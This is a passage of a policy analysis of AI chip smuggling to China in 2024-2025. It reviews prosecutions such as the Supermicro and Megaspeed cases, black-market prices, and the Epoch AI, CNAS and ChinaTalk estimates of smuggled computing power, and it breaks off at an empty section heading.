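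Legal deliveries in 2026 were small relative to demand, so they don't show whether large numbers of legal chips would displace smuggling. The companies that each received about 10,000 H200s may well have rented less computing from operators that use smuggled servers. The deliveries also came during a crackdown that was raising smugglers' costs, and black-market prices might have risen further without them.

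China's release of the Hong Kong stockpile would be a better test. The stockpile reportedly holds 600,000 chips, enough to fill 75,000 servers at a fraction of the black-market price. Releasing it should bring the price of smuggled H200s close to the official one. If the price of Blackwell servers also fell sharply, that would show that H200s are a good substitute for much of what buyers now use Blackwells for. If Blackwell servers still sold for about 20 million yuan, the critics would be right that legal sales of older chips do not affect the most profitable part of the smuggling trade.

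The effect on the Chinese chip industry is also hard to judge. China's government kept limiting imports after the United States offered first the H20 and then the much better H200, so loosening the controls did not persuade it to change course. Huang could argue that the offer came too late, because years of controls had convinced Chinese officials that American supply was unreliable. But the import limits would also be expected if, as his critics could argue, China wanted its own chip industry in any case.

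### Licensed chips as a source for smugglers

Legally sold chips could also be resold on the black market. At January's official price, a licensed buyer paid about $220,000 for eight H200s that dealers were offering for $860,000 by October. Reselling them would have earned a gross margin of up to $640,000 per server, about four times the margin on a smuggled B200 server in mid-2025.

The large internet companies on the US list have good reasons not to resell the chips without a licence. They need the chips themselves, and unlicensed resale would put their business abroad at risk. The smaller companies that store, transport and install the chips have less to lose, and a stockpile that sits idle in Hong Kong for months gives them opportunities to resell some of it.

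Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many or who received them. If an H200 slips past Chinese customs and reaches the company named in the licence, the shipment breaks no US rule, so the chip does not count as smuggled in the sense used here. If it goes to a different company, the sale is a diversion that the licence made possible.

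Licensed sales also make smuggling harder to detect. Before 2026, an H200 in a mainland data centre was strong evidence that someone had broken US export controls. Now that some H200s are there lawfully, an investigator has to establish which shipment a chip came from, and a dealer can pass off smuggled H200s as surplus from a licensed buyer. Blackwell chips do not present this problem because the United States has not approved their sale to China.

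## The smuggling cases of 2024 and 2025

Black-market prices reflect how badly Chinese buyers wanted smuggled servers, but prosecutions, press investigations and trade records are the best evidence of who delivered them and how many arrived. This evidence usually becomes public long after the chips have moved. Most export-control investigations take years, according to David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates cited in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Many of the prosecutions announced in 2026 concern chips that moved in 2024 and 2025, so counting announcements by year would make smuggling appear to have grown later than it did.

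The facts are also better established in some cases than in others. A guilty plea is an admission, an indictment is an allegation not yet tested in court, and a gap between a company's purchases and its inventory supports only an inference. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, with some guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

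The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* set out the first charges in March 2026. The department added a defendant on 8 December in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

| When the chips moved | Chips or value | Route | Source | Legal status |
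|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | Vietnam, India and Malaysia | C4ADS | Inferred from trade records |
| 2024 or shortly before | Orders worth $103 million, $120 million and $230 million | Brokers | Epoch AI | Described to reporters; untested in court |
| 2024 or earlier | Servers worth $390 million | Singapore | Epoch AI | Fraud charges in Singapore |
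| 2023 to November 2025 | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed | Malaysia | Epoch AI | Inferred from inventory; company not charged |
| 2024 to 2025 | Servers worth $2.5 billion sold to one company, at least $510 million of them sent to China in spring 2025 | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | US Department of Justice | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two fugitives |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100s | Malaysia and Thailand | Gerut | Alleged by prosecutors |
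| October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed attempts | Out of the United States | US Department of Justice | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two more men charged |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips worth $1.7 million | Resellers | C4ADS | Found in Chinese procurement records |

Some of these rows may overlap, so adding up their values would count some servers twice.

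### The orders dealers described in 2024

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many had only dozens of chips to sell each month. In August, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

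Epoch AI compiled these and other reports from the period, and its list includes three large deals. A seller named as Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips for $103 million, probably the large order that The New York Times described. A broker who calls himself William arranged the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. The buyer was a Chinese electrical appliance company, and the order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. A third seller, called Mike, handled 4,800 chips for $230 million.

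The three deals work out to $48,000 to $52,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Mike's servers would have cost about $180 million from the manufacturer, or $37,500 per chip. He sold them for around $50 million more, a premium of 28%. If the servers in the other two deals cost the same per chip, their premiums were 33% and 37%. All three premiums are close to the median of 30% for that period, as expected, because the median is partly based on the same reporting.

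Brokers have a reason to exaggerate their sales, since a reputation for large deals attracts customers. But others were trying to place orders of this size. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 an Atlanta man, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. According to Gerut, a company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later one for 500 servers also failed. The authorities accuse English and two partners of planning to send the servers through Thailand, and took all three into custody in March 2026. English's lawyer declined to comment.

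Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The failed orders of 2023 show that a seller's checks can stop a very large deal. They also suggest that by 2024 smugglers' success had grown more than their ambition.

Trade records mostly show much smaller shipments. The 50 that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China were worth an average of $268,000, roughly the price of one Hopper server. C4ADS could find only shipments whose records name the chips, and large smugglers have the most reason to omit those names. It believes its totals are almost certainly too low.

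The Singapore case involved far more money. Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI's list appears to split the case into two entries, $140 million for a man named Li Ming and $250 million for a company called Aperia, with about 15,600 H100s in total. That is exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI probably calculated the number of chips from the dollar amounts. At $37,500 per chip, the price implied by Mike's deal, $390 million would buy only about 10,400. The charges concern what the men told the server suppliers, so convictions alone would not prove that the chips reached China.

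### Operation Gatekeeper and the Florida case

Operation Gatekeeper is one of the best-established cases because a central figure, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, as did his company, Hao Global. According to court documents cited by the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

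Much of that may never have reached China. Epoch AI concludes from the plea agreement that 1,776 chips probably did. At $30,000 to $37,500 each, they would be worth $53 million to $67 million, or about a third to two-fifths of the total.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in New York. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), prosecutors allege that both men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. If the allegation is true, employees of at least one Chinese AI company were involved in getting the chips out of the United States, and the company did not simply buy them from a dealer in China.

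The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump decided to make the H200 eligible for a licence. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling that chip.

The Florida case is smaller and covers part of the same period. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a Tampa property company as a front to send 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s, which the government wants to confiscate. The 400 A100s that allegedly got through have the processing power of only 126 H100s by Epoch AI's measure.

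Shipments in both cases began in October 2024, six months before the H20 ban, so the ban cannot be the reason these networks started. It may have brought such networks more customers.

New cases are still emerging. On 1 October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on charges of smuggling servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged total of more than $300 million is nearly twice that of Operation Gatekeeper. If the shipments date from 2024 or 2025, they add substantially to the known cases from those years.

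### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allege that the three sold servers to a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, and that it sent the servers on to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story. That month, BIS issued the rule ending legal sales of the A800 and H800.

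Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but not all of them necessarily reached China. Prosecutors allege that most did, arguing that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. Prosecutors tie $510 million of the $2.5 billion to the period from late April to mid-May 2025.

Purchases of $2.5 billion over two years average about $24 million a week. If the $510 million moved in about three weeks, the rate was $170 million a week, seven times as high. The US Department of Justice says the scheme became "more brazen over time", but its announcement gives no totals by year. The weeks it singled out may have been unusually busy because of the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline. The comparison therefore shows how quickly the network could allegedly move servers at its peak, but is a poor guide to how much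 its yearly volume grew.

If all the servers shipped in those weeks held B200s and cost $326,000 each, there were about 1,560 servers with about 12,500 chips. The three large deals from the 2024 reporting total 9,200 chips. The shipments may also have included H100s and H200s, however, since the charges cover those chips too.

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China. At the B200 price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $690 million, or somewhat less if they held Hopper chips.

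Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and the court has set his sentencing for 8 September 2027. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the full $2.5 billion or prove the case against the others. A cooperating defendant also has a reason to tell prosecutors what they want to hear.

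Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The judge initially scheduled his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware. The court postponed it after a grand jury subpoena for documents became known, and Liaw's lawyer argued that the subpoena could produce material for the defence (Fortune, 2026). Liaw is now due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive.

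Since the first charges became public, Supermicro has stressed that it is not a defendant, beginning that day with *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it disclosed that it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. In December it nonetheless blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. None of the three accused worked in technical support, so the company's own investigation evidently found failings beyond theirs, though not necessarily crimes.

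### What is known about Megaspeed

Until December 2026, the public evidence suggesting that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had diverted chips to China was largely a gap between its imports and its inventory. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would have cost about $1.7 billion. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit, or with another owner outside China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

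In new charges on 8 December, US prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of financing server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating shipments to China. They say his company has ties to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Shao is a fugitive believed to be in China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

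The charges do not account for the missing 50,000 chips. They concern Supermicro servers, whereas earlier reporting named Nvidia and Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies. But prosecutors now allege that Shao took part in the same $2.5 billion scheme as Liaw and Chang, so the two cases are more closely connected than they seemed.

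Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw later tried to order more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through another company, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). In July messages quoted in the indictment, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly, to "catch up the early market share".

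At the B200's US price, 256 servers would cost about $83 million. The quoted message is about getting servers before competitors and mentions no change in US policy. For this order at least, new supply seems to have mattered more than the H20 ban, which the United States agreed to lift that same month.

Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says it complies with US export controls. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the company is also conducting an internal investigation. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025 and says it is cooperating with the US government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that the company had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

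Huang is not an impartial witness, since he has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Huang also made his statement before the new charges, and Nvidia has since said in a regulatory filing that it is examining possible export control violations.

 The filing dates from the week of his testimony and delayed the company's quarterly report.

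### Larger orders, newer chips and different buyers

The smuggled chips became more advanced over the two years. The Florida shipments of late 2024 consisted of A100s, the Operation Gatekeeper case involved H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI dates the first B200s in the Supermicro case to April 2025. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with the still newer B300, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

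Dollar values understate this change. A B200 server cost about $326,000 in mid-2025, 9% more than the $300,000 implied by Mike's purchase price for a server with eight H100s, but it has about 2.3 times the processing power. A smuggler who spent the same amount on B200s as on H100s therefore delivered roughly twice as much computing power.

Orders also got larger. The dealers of 2024 mostly described selling dozens or hundreds of chips, with a few deals in the thousands, while the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve tens of thousands. An intermediary buying that many servers needs a plausible reason, and a cloud company has one. This fits Grunewald and Aird's estimate that using a real cloud business as a front would be the cheaper way to smuggle in bulk.

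There is less evidence about the final buyers. In the 2024 reporting, an appliance company placed the $120 million order. In 2025, the Financial Times found that data-centre operators were the main customers of dealers such as Gate of the Era. There were still smaller buyers, including the universities and research institutes that bought the 56 chips in the procurement records. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, according to C4ADS.

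Part of the apparent growth may come from where investigators looked. Large schemes attract more attention than small ones, and US prosecutors brought more cases as export enforcement became a priority. Reporters in 2024 also looked for large deals, yet the largest from that period on Epoch AI's list is worth $230 million, less than half of what Company-1 allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025. But Company-1 was already buying servers in 2024, and its purchases became public only in 2026. The cases known at the time therefore understated smuggling in 2024, and comparing them with the 2025 cases exaggerates the growth.

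## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled in each year

Known cases include only the smuggling that someone noticed, so researchers must estimate yearly totals. The earliest figures were guesses and forecasts. In October 2023, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, estimated that the number of controlled chips reaching China that year was "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands". Fist and Grunewald thought smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year with a concerted effort. They later said their forecast for 2024 was an even chance of more than 12,500 chips, given such an effort.

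In the longer study behind that forecast, Grunewald and Aird were more cautious. They expected a concerted effort to bring in 5,500 chips in 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000, and put the chance of more than 25,000 at one in five. They set the figure low partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

The guess for 2023 still looks fairly accurate. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. The forecast for 2024 now looks much too low, since later estimates for that year are more than ten times as high.

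### The 2024 estimate

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They modelled smuggling through small sellers supplied by shell companies and through cloud companies that serve as fronts, and chose a plausible range for each unknown quantity.

| Pathway | Unknown quantity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small sellers | Number of sellers | 38 to 150 |
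| Small sellers | Chips sold per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Number of fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud fronts | Chips bought per front per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Share of those chips sent to China | 40% to 99% |

The range for sellers is based on the roughly 70 distributors that The Wall Street Journal found in 2024. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own online search, and assumed the true number could be anywhere from half to double that. They had much less evidence on cloud fronts. They assumed that at most a quarter of the cloud providers in a country would be smuggling, and that a front would keep its orders below 100,000 chips to avoid news coverage. A front would also have to keep some chips running, because a data centre with few customers and a small electricity bill looks suspicious.

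Grunewald and Fist then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each unknown quantity, multiplies the values to get a total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both pathways did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

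Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 sellers and about 1,560 chips per seller per year, gives a rough estimate of 118,000 chips a year. Cloud fronts would add roughly 60,000 in the years when smugglers used them, which helps to explain why the model's median is somewhat higher. The model gives a 90% chance that the true number is between about 17,000 and 772,000.

Most of that uncertainty comes from sales per seller. The highest estimate of sales per seller is 59 times the lowest, while the highest estimate of the number of sellers is only four times the lowest. News reports suggested that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, and 75 sellers at that rate would have sold only 15,000 chips. The median estimate is nine times that total because Grunewald and Fist assumed that a few sellers were far bigger than the rest. Reporters had found single deals for 2,000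 to 4,800 chips, which gave the assumption some support. The Supermicro charges of 2026 revealed a buyer operating on a much larger scale in 2024, which makes the assumption look more plausible than it did at the time.

Grunewald and Fist also searched the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao for controlled chips on sale in December 2024. After checking the results by hand, they found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the sellers held about 98,000 chips.

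That is close to the model's estimate, but the match is weak evidence for it. The listings show stock at one moment, while the model estimates sales over a year. Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba gave their stock. Some listings were probably fake, and several brokers may have been advertising the same chips, but the biggest deals probably never appeared online. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

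### Epoch AI's estimate from known cases

In April 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of chip smuggling to China for both 2024 and 2025. It calculated the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted abroad and the other on chips resold in China.

The diversion-side estimate starts with known cases, which together involve about 157,000 chips with as much processing power as 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divided the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found.

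The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the processing power in the known cases. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range for each, the known cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20%, Epoch AI's central allowance for inaccurate reporting, leaves about 150,000. The table shows how the estimated total changes with the detection rate.

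| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for the diversion side is about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The totals in the table cover nearly all of that interval, so the detection rate is the main source of uncertainty.

Epoch AI's report gives two ranges for this rate. The main text has 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. Epoch AI does not appear to have published the code that would show which range it used. The difference hardly affects the central estimate of smuggling, because the medians are almost the same, but it matters more for the low end, where a rate of 60% implies a third more smuggling than 80%.

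Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew on research into other offences, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chip smuggling should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The Supermicro case supports this, as one investigation uncovered about two years of purchases. But smugglers who stopped before being caught, or whose cases are still under seal, would not appear in the data.

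Dividing by the detection rate also multiplies any error in the known cases. At a rate of 25%, every chip wrongly included adds four to the total. The 600,000 in the example falls to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rises to about 790,000 if all of them did. The December 2026 charges link the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases, so some servers may be counted in both.

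New cases create a similar problem. When prosecutors uncover a scheme, more of the existing smuggling is known, so the detection rate should rise and the estimated total need not change much. A researcher who adds the new chips to the detected count but keeps the old detection rate will raise the total by four times the number of chips in the case.

### Epoch AI's estimate from sellers in China

Epoch AI estimated resales as Grunewald and Fist did, by multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller. It kept their range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also kept their range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, except during the H20 ban, when it raised the upper end to 40,000 a year to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

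Epoch AI changed its model's random draws to combine two methods, so that sellers share good and bad years but also differ from one another. Drawing only one average sales figure for the whole market makes the total vary too widely from draw to draw. Using only separate figures for each seller makes the total look more certain than it is, because high and low draws cancel out.

Some buyers import chips themselves rather than through a seller whom a reporter could find. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers and brokers, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scaled up its total to include the rest. The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

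Epoch AI combined the resale and diversion estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. This produced a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median is closer to the resale figure despite the weights because a high draw raises an average more than a low draw lowers it. For example, if each estimate were equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, each would have a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each would give nine equally likely results, with a median of 650,000.

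Averaging the two sides also narrows the range, since both are rarely very high or very low at once. This is reasonable only if their errors are unrelated, but the two sides share some evidence. Five of the known cases appear on both sides, and the Financial Times probably saw some of the same servers that prosecutors later traced to Supermicro. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

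### The ChinaTalk estimate

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, appeared in early April 2026, a few weeks before Epoch AI's report. (Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, which must be a slip, because the article covers all of 2025 and uses the Supermicro charges of March 2026.)

For 2024, Zakaria used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100. For 2025, his own simulation, which accounted for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times investigation, gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro charges, so that one case raised the estimate by 30%.

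The table shows the estimates as Epoch AI compiled them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
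| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in processing power than in number of chips because the researchers assumed different mixes of chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older A100s, while Epoch AI put the share of Hopper chips at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a higher share than Zakaria assumed. Zakaria's total for both years also doesn't account for the A100s in the CNAS figure, and would be about 415,000 if he had used Epoch AI's conversion of that figure.

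### How much smuggling grew between the two years

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the number of smuggled chips rose by 66% from 2024 to 2025, while their combined processing power tripled. The average smuggled chip was slightly less powerful than an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 times as powerful as an H100 in 2025. Slightly more than half of the growth in processing power therefore came from better chips, and the rest came from a larger number of them.

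The intervals for the two years overlap a great deal, so they leave open the possibility that smuggling did not grow. But the growth rate could be more reliable than either total, because some errors would affect both years in the same way. If the detection rate was really 10% in both years, for example, both totals are too low by the same factor and the growth between them is unchanged.

However, part of the growth comes from assumptions. In the resale estimate, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the number of sellers falls from about 75 in 2024 to 63 in 2025, so any rise in the number of chips must come mostly from the larger sellers that the model allows for during the H20 ban. In the diversion estimate, investigators had less time to uncover 2025 shipments before Epoch AI published, so they may have found a smaller share of them. If so, using a single detection rate for both years could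 make the growth look too small.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures are even less suitable for showing when smuggling grew. It divided the 2024 total in proportion to H100 production in the previous quarter, which puts about 18% of the chips in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady rise over that year therefore comes from an assumption about supply. For 2025, it based the division on the periods before, during and after the H20 ban, so the quarterly pattern partly reflects its assumptions about the ban.

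### Why agreement between the estimates is weak evidence

The three estimates are within a factor of two of one another, but they depend heavily on one another, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if researchers had reached them separately. Zakaria used the CNAS median for 2024 unchanged, and the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations for 2024, and the two later estimates both use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro charges for 2025. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. If The Wall Street Journal's count of sellers was badly off, it would have distorted all three estimates in the same direction.

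The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate is the most independent part because it starts from charges and missing inventory instead of counts of sellers. Its total is similar to the resale side's, which is somewhat reassuring. But the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, a range wide enough to be consistent with almost any plausible total.

Customs records provide a check that doesn't rely on dealers or prosecutors. Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April report, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Fisman and Wei used the same method to study tariff evasion, but here the importing country recorded more than the exporting one. This is consistent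 with smuggling, because exporters in Malaysia need to hide the chips but importers in China can declare them.

At $300,000 to $326,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 80,000 to 85,000 chips, or less than a fifth of Epoch AI's total for the two years. Some of the gap may reflect legal trade, such as ordinary servers that passed through Malaysia and that the two countries recorded differently. The gap also leaves out other transit countries and any chips that smugglers declared as something else. It supports the view that smuggling was large, but it covers too little of the trade to show which estimate is closest. The shipments that C4ADS traced were worth far less than the gap.

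### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and comparable to what the American AI company xAI had at the time. China had also acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own chipmakers, so the smuggled share is about a fifth at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and more than half at the high end.

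ChinaTalk gives a lower share, partly because it counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Smuggled chips make up 16% of this total, or 25% of the computing power physically in China. Using Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips instead of Zakaria's raises the 25% share to 33%, so the two sources' estimates differ mainly in the amount smuggled.

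Grunewald and Fist estimated a much lower share for 2024 alone. They put smuggled chips at 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of its capacity for running models (range 1% to 30%). The second share is smaller because legal H20s are well suited to running models. Both shares are low partly because Grunewald and Fist assumed China had a very large number of Huawei chips. They calculated that parts already made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could yield between 750,000 and 1.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Zakaria, using Epoch AI's later data, counted only about 650,000 in total. With fewer Huawei chips in the comparison, the smuggled share for 2024 would have been higher.

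All these shares depend on how well Chinese chips work in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but this is measured by the chips' rated speed, which may differ from real performance. If Huawei's chips fall short of their ratings, smuggled Nvidia chips provide a larger share of China's usable computing power than estimated. Breakdowns lower the smuggled share, because the estimates count chips delivered and smuggled chips are harder to repair when they fail.

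The day after Zakaria's article, his ChinaTalk colleague Nick Corvino published an estimate based on demand. He estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two had worked separately and compared notes only at the end. Corvino acknowledged that his approach involved much more guesswork. The match is also much better evidence for the total than for the smuggled part, because halving Zakaria's smuggling estimate would lower his total only to about 2.6 million, still close to Corvino's.

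## How much of the rise the control changes explain

Epoch AI's median estimates show smuggling growing from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI describes this growth as "partially driven by changes in export controls" but does not estimate how large that part was. It names two changes that made smuggling more rewarding: the October 2023 rule and the H20 ban of April 2025. Only the H20 ban was introduced after 2024. The October 2023 rule applied throughout both years, so it helps explain why people smuggled chips at all, but it can explain the growth only if its effects built up slowly.

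### More chips and better chips

The median number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 to 280,000, a factor of 1.66. The median processing power rose from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 3.02. Dividing the second factor by the first gives the growth in processing power per chip:

3.02 ÷ 1.66 = 1.82

The medians imply that smuggled chips averaged 0.94 H100-equivalents each in 2024 and 1.71 in 2025. The move from Hopper to Blackwell accounts for this increase. In its list of cases, Epoch AI appears to count a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 given by the chips' specifications. A mix of half Blackwells and half H100s would therefore average about 1.75 H100-equivalents per chip, close to the 2025 figure.

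The table divides up the increase.

| Source of the increase | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|
| 111,000 more chips, at the 2024 average power | 104,000 |
| Better chips in place of the original 169,000 | 131,000 |
| The extra power of the 111,000 additional chips | 86,000 |
| Total | 321,000 |

If smugglers had kept delivering the chips of 2024, processing power would have grown by only about a third as much.

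The United States did not change the legal status of Blackwell chips in 2025. Smugglers switched to them because Nvidia did, and so did lawful customers. By January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Smugglers would very likely have switched even without the H20 ban.

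Existing controls still contributed to the rise, because their thresholds stay fixed while chips improve. Compared with an H20, an H100 has about 6.7 times the processing power and a B200 has fifteen times. The gap between what a Chinese company could buy lawfully and what it could buy from a smuggler more than doubled without any change in the rules, so this part of the rise can't be attributed to control changes.

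### Whether the number of chips rose at all

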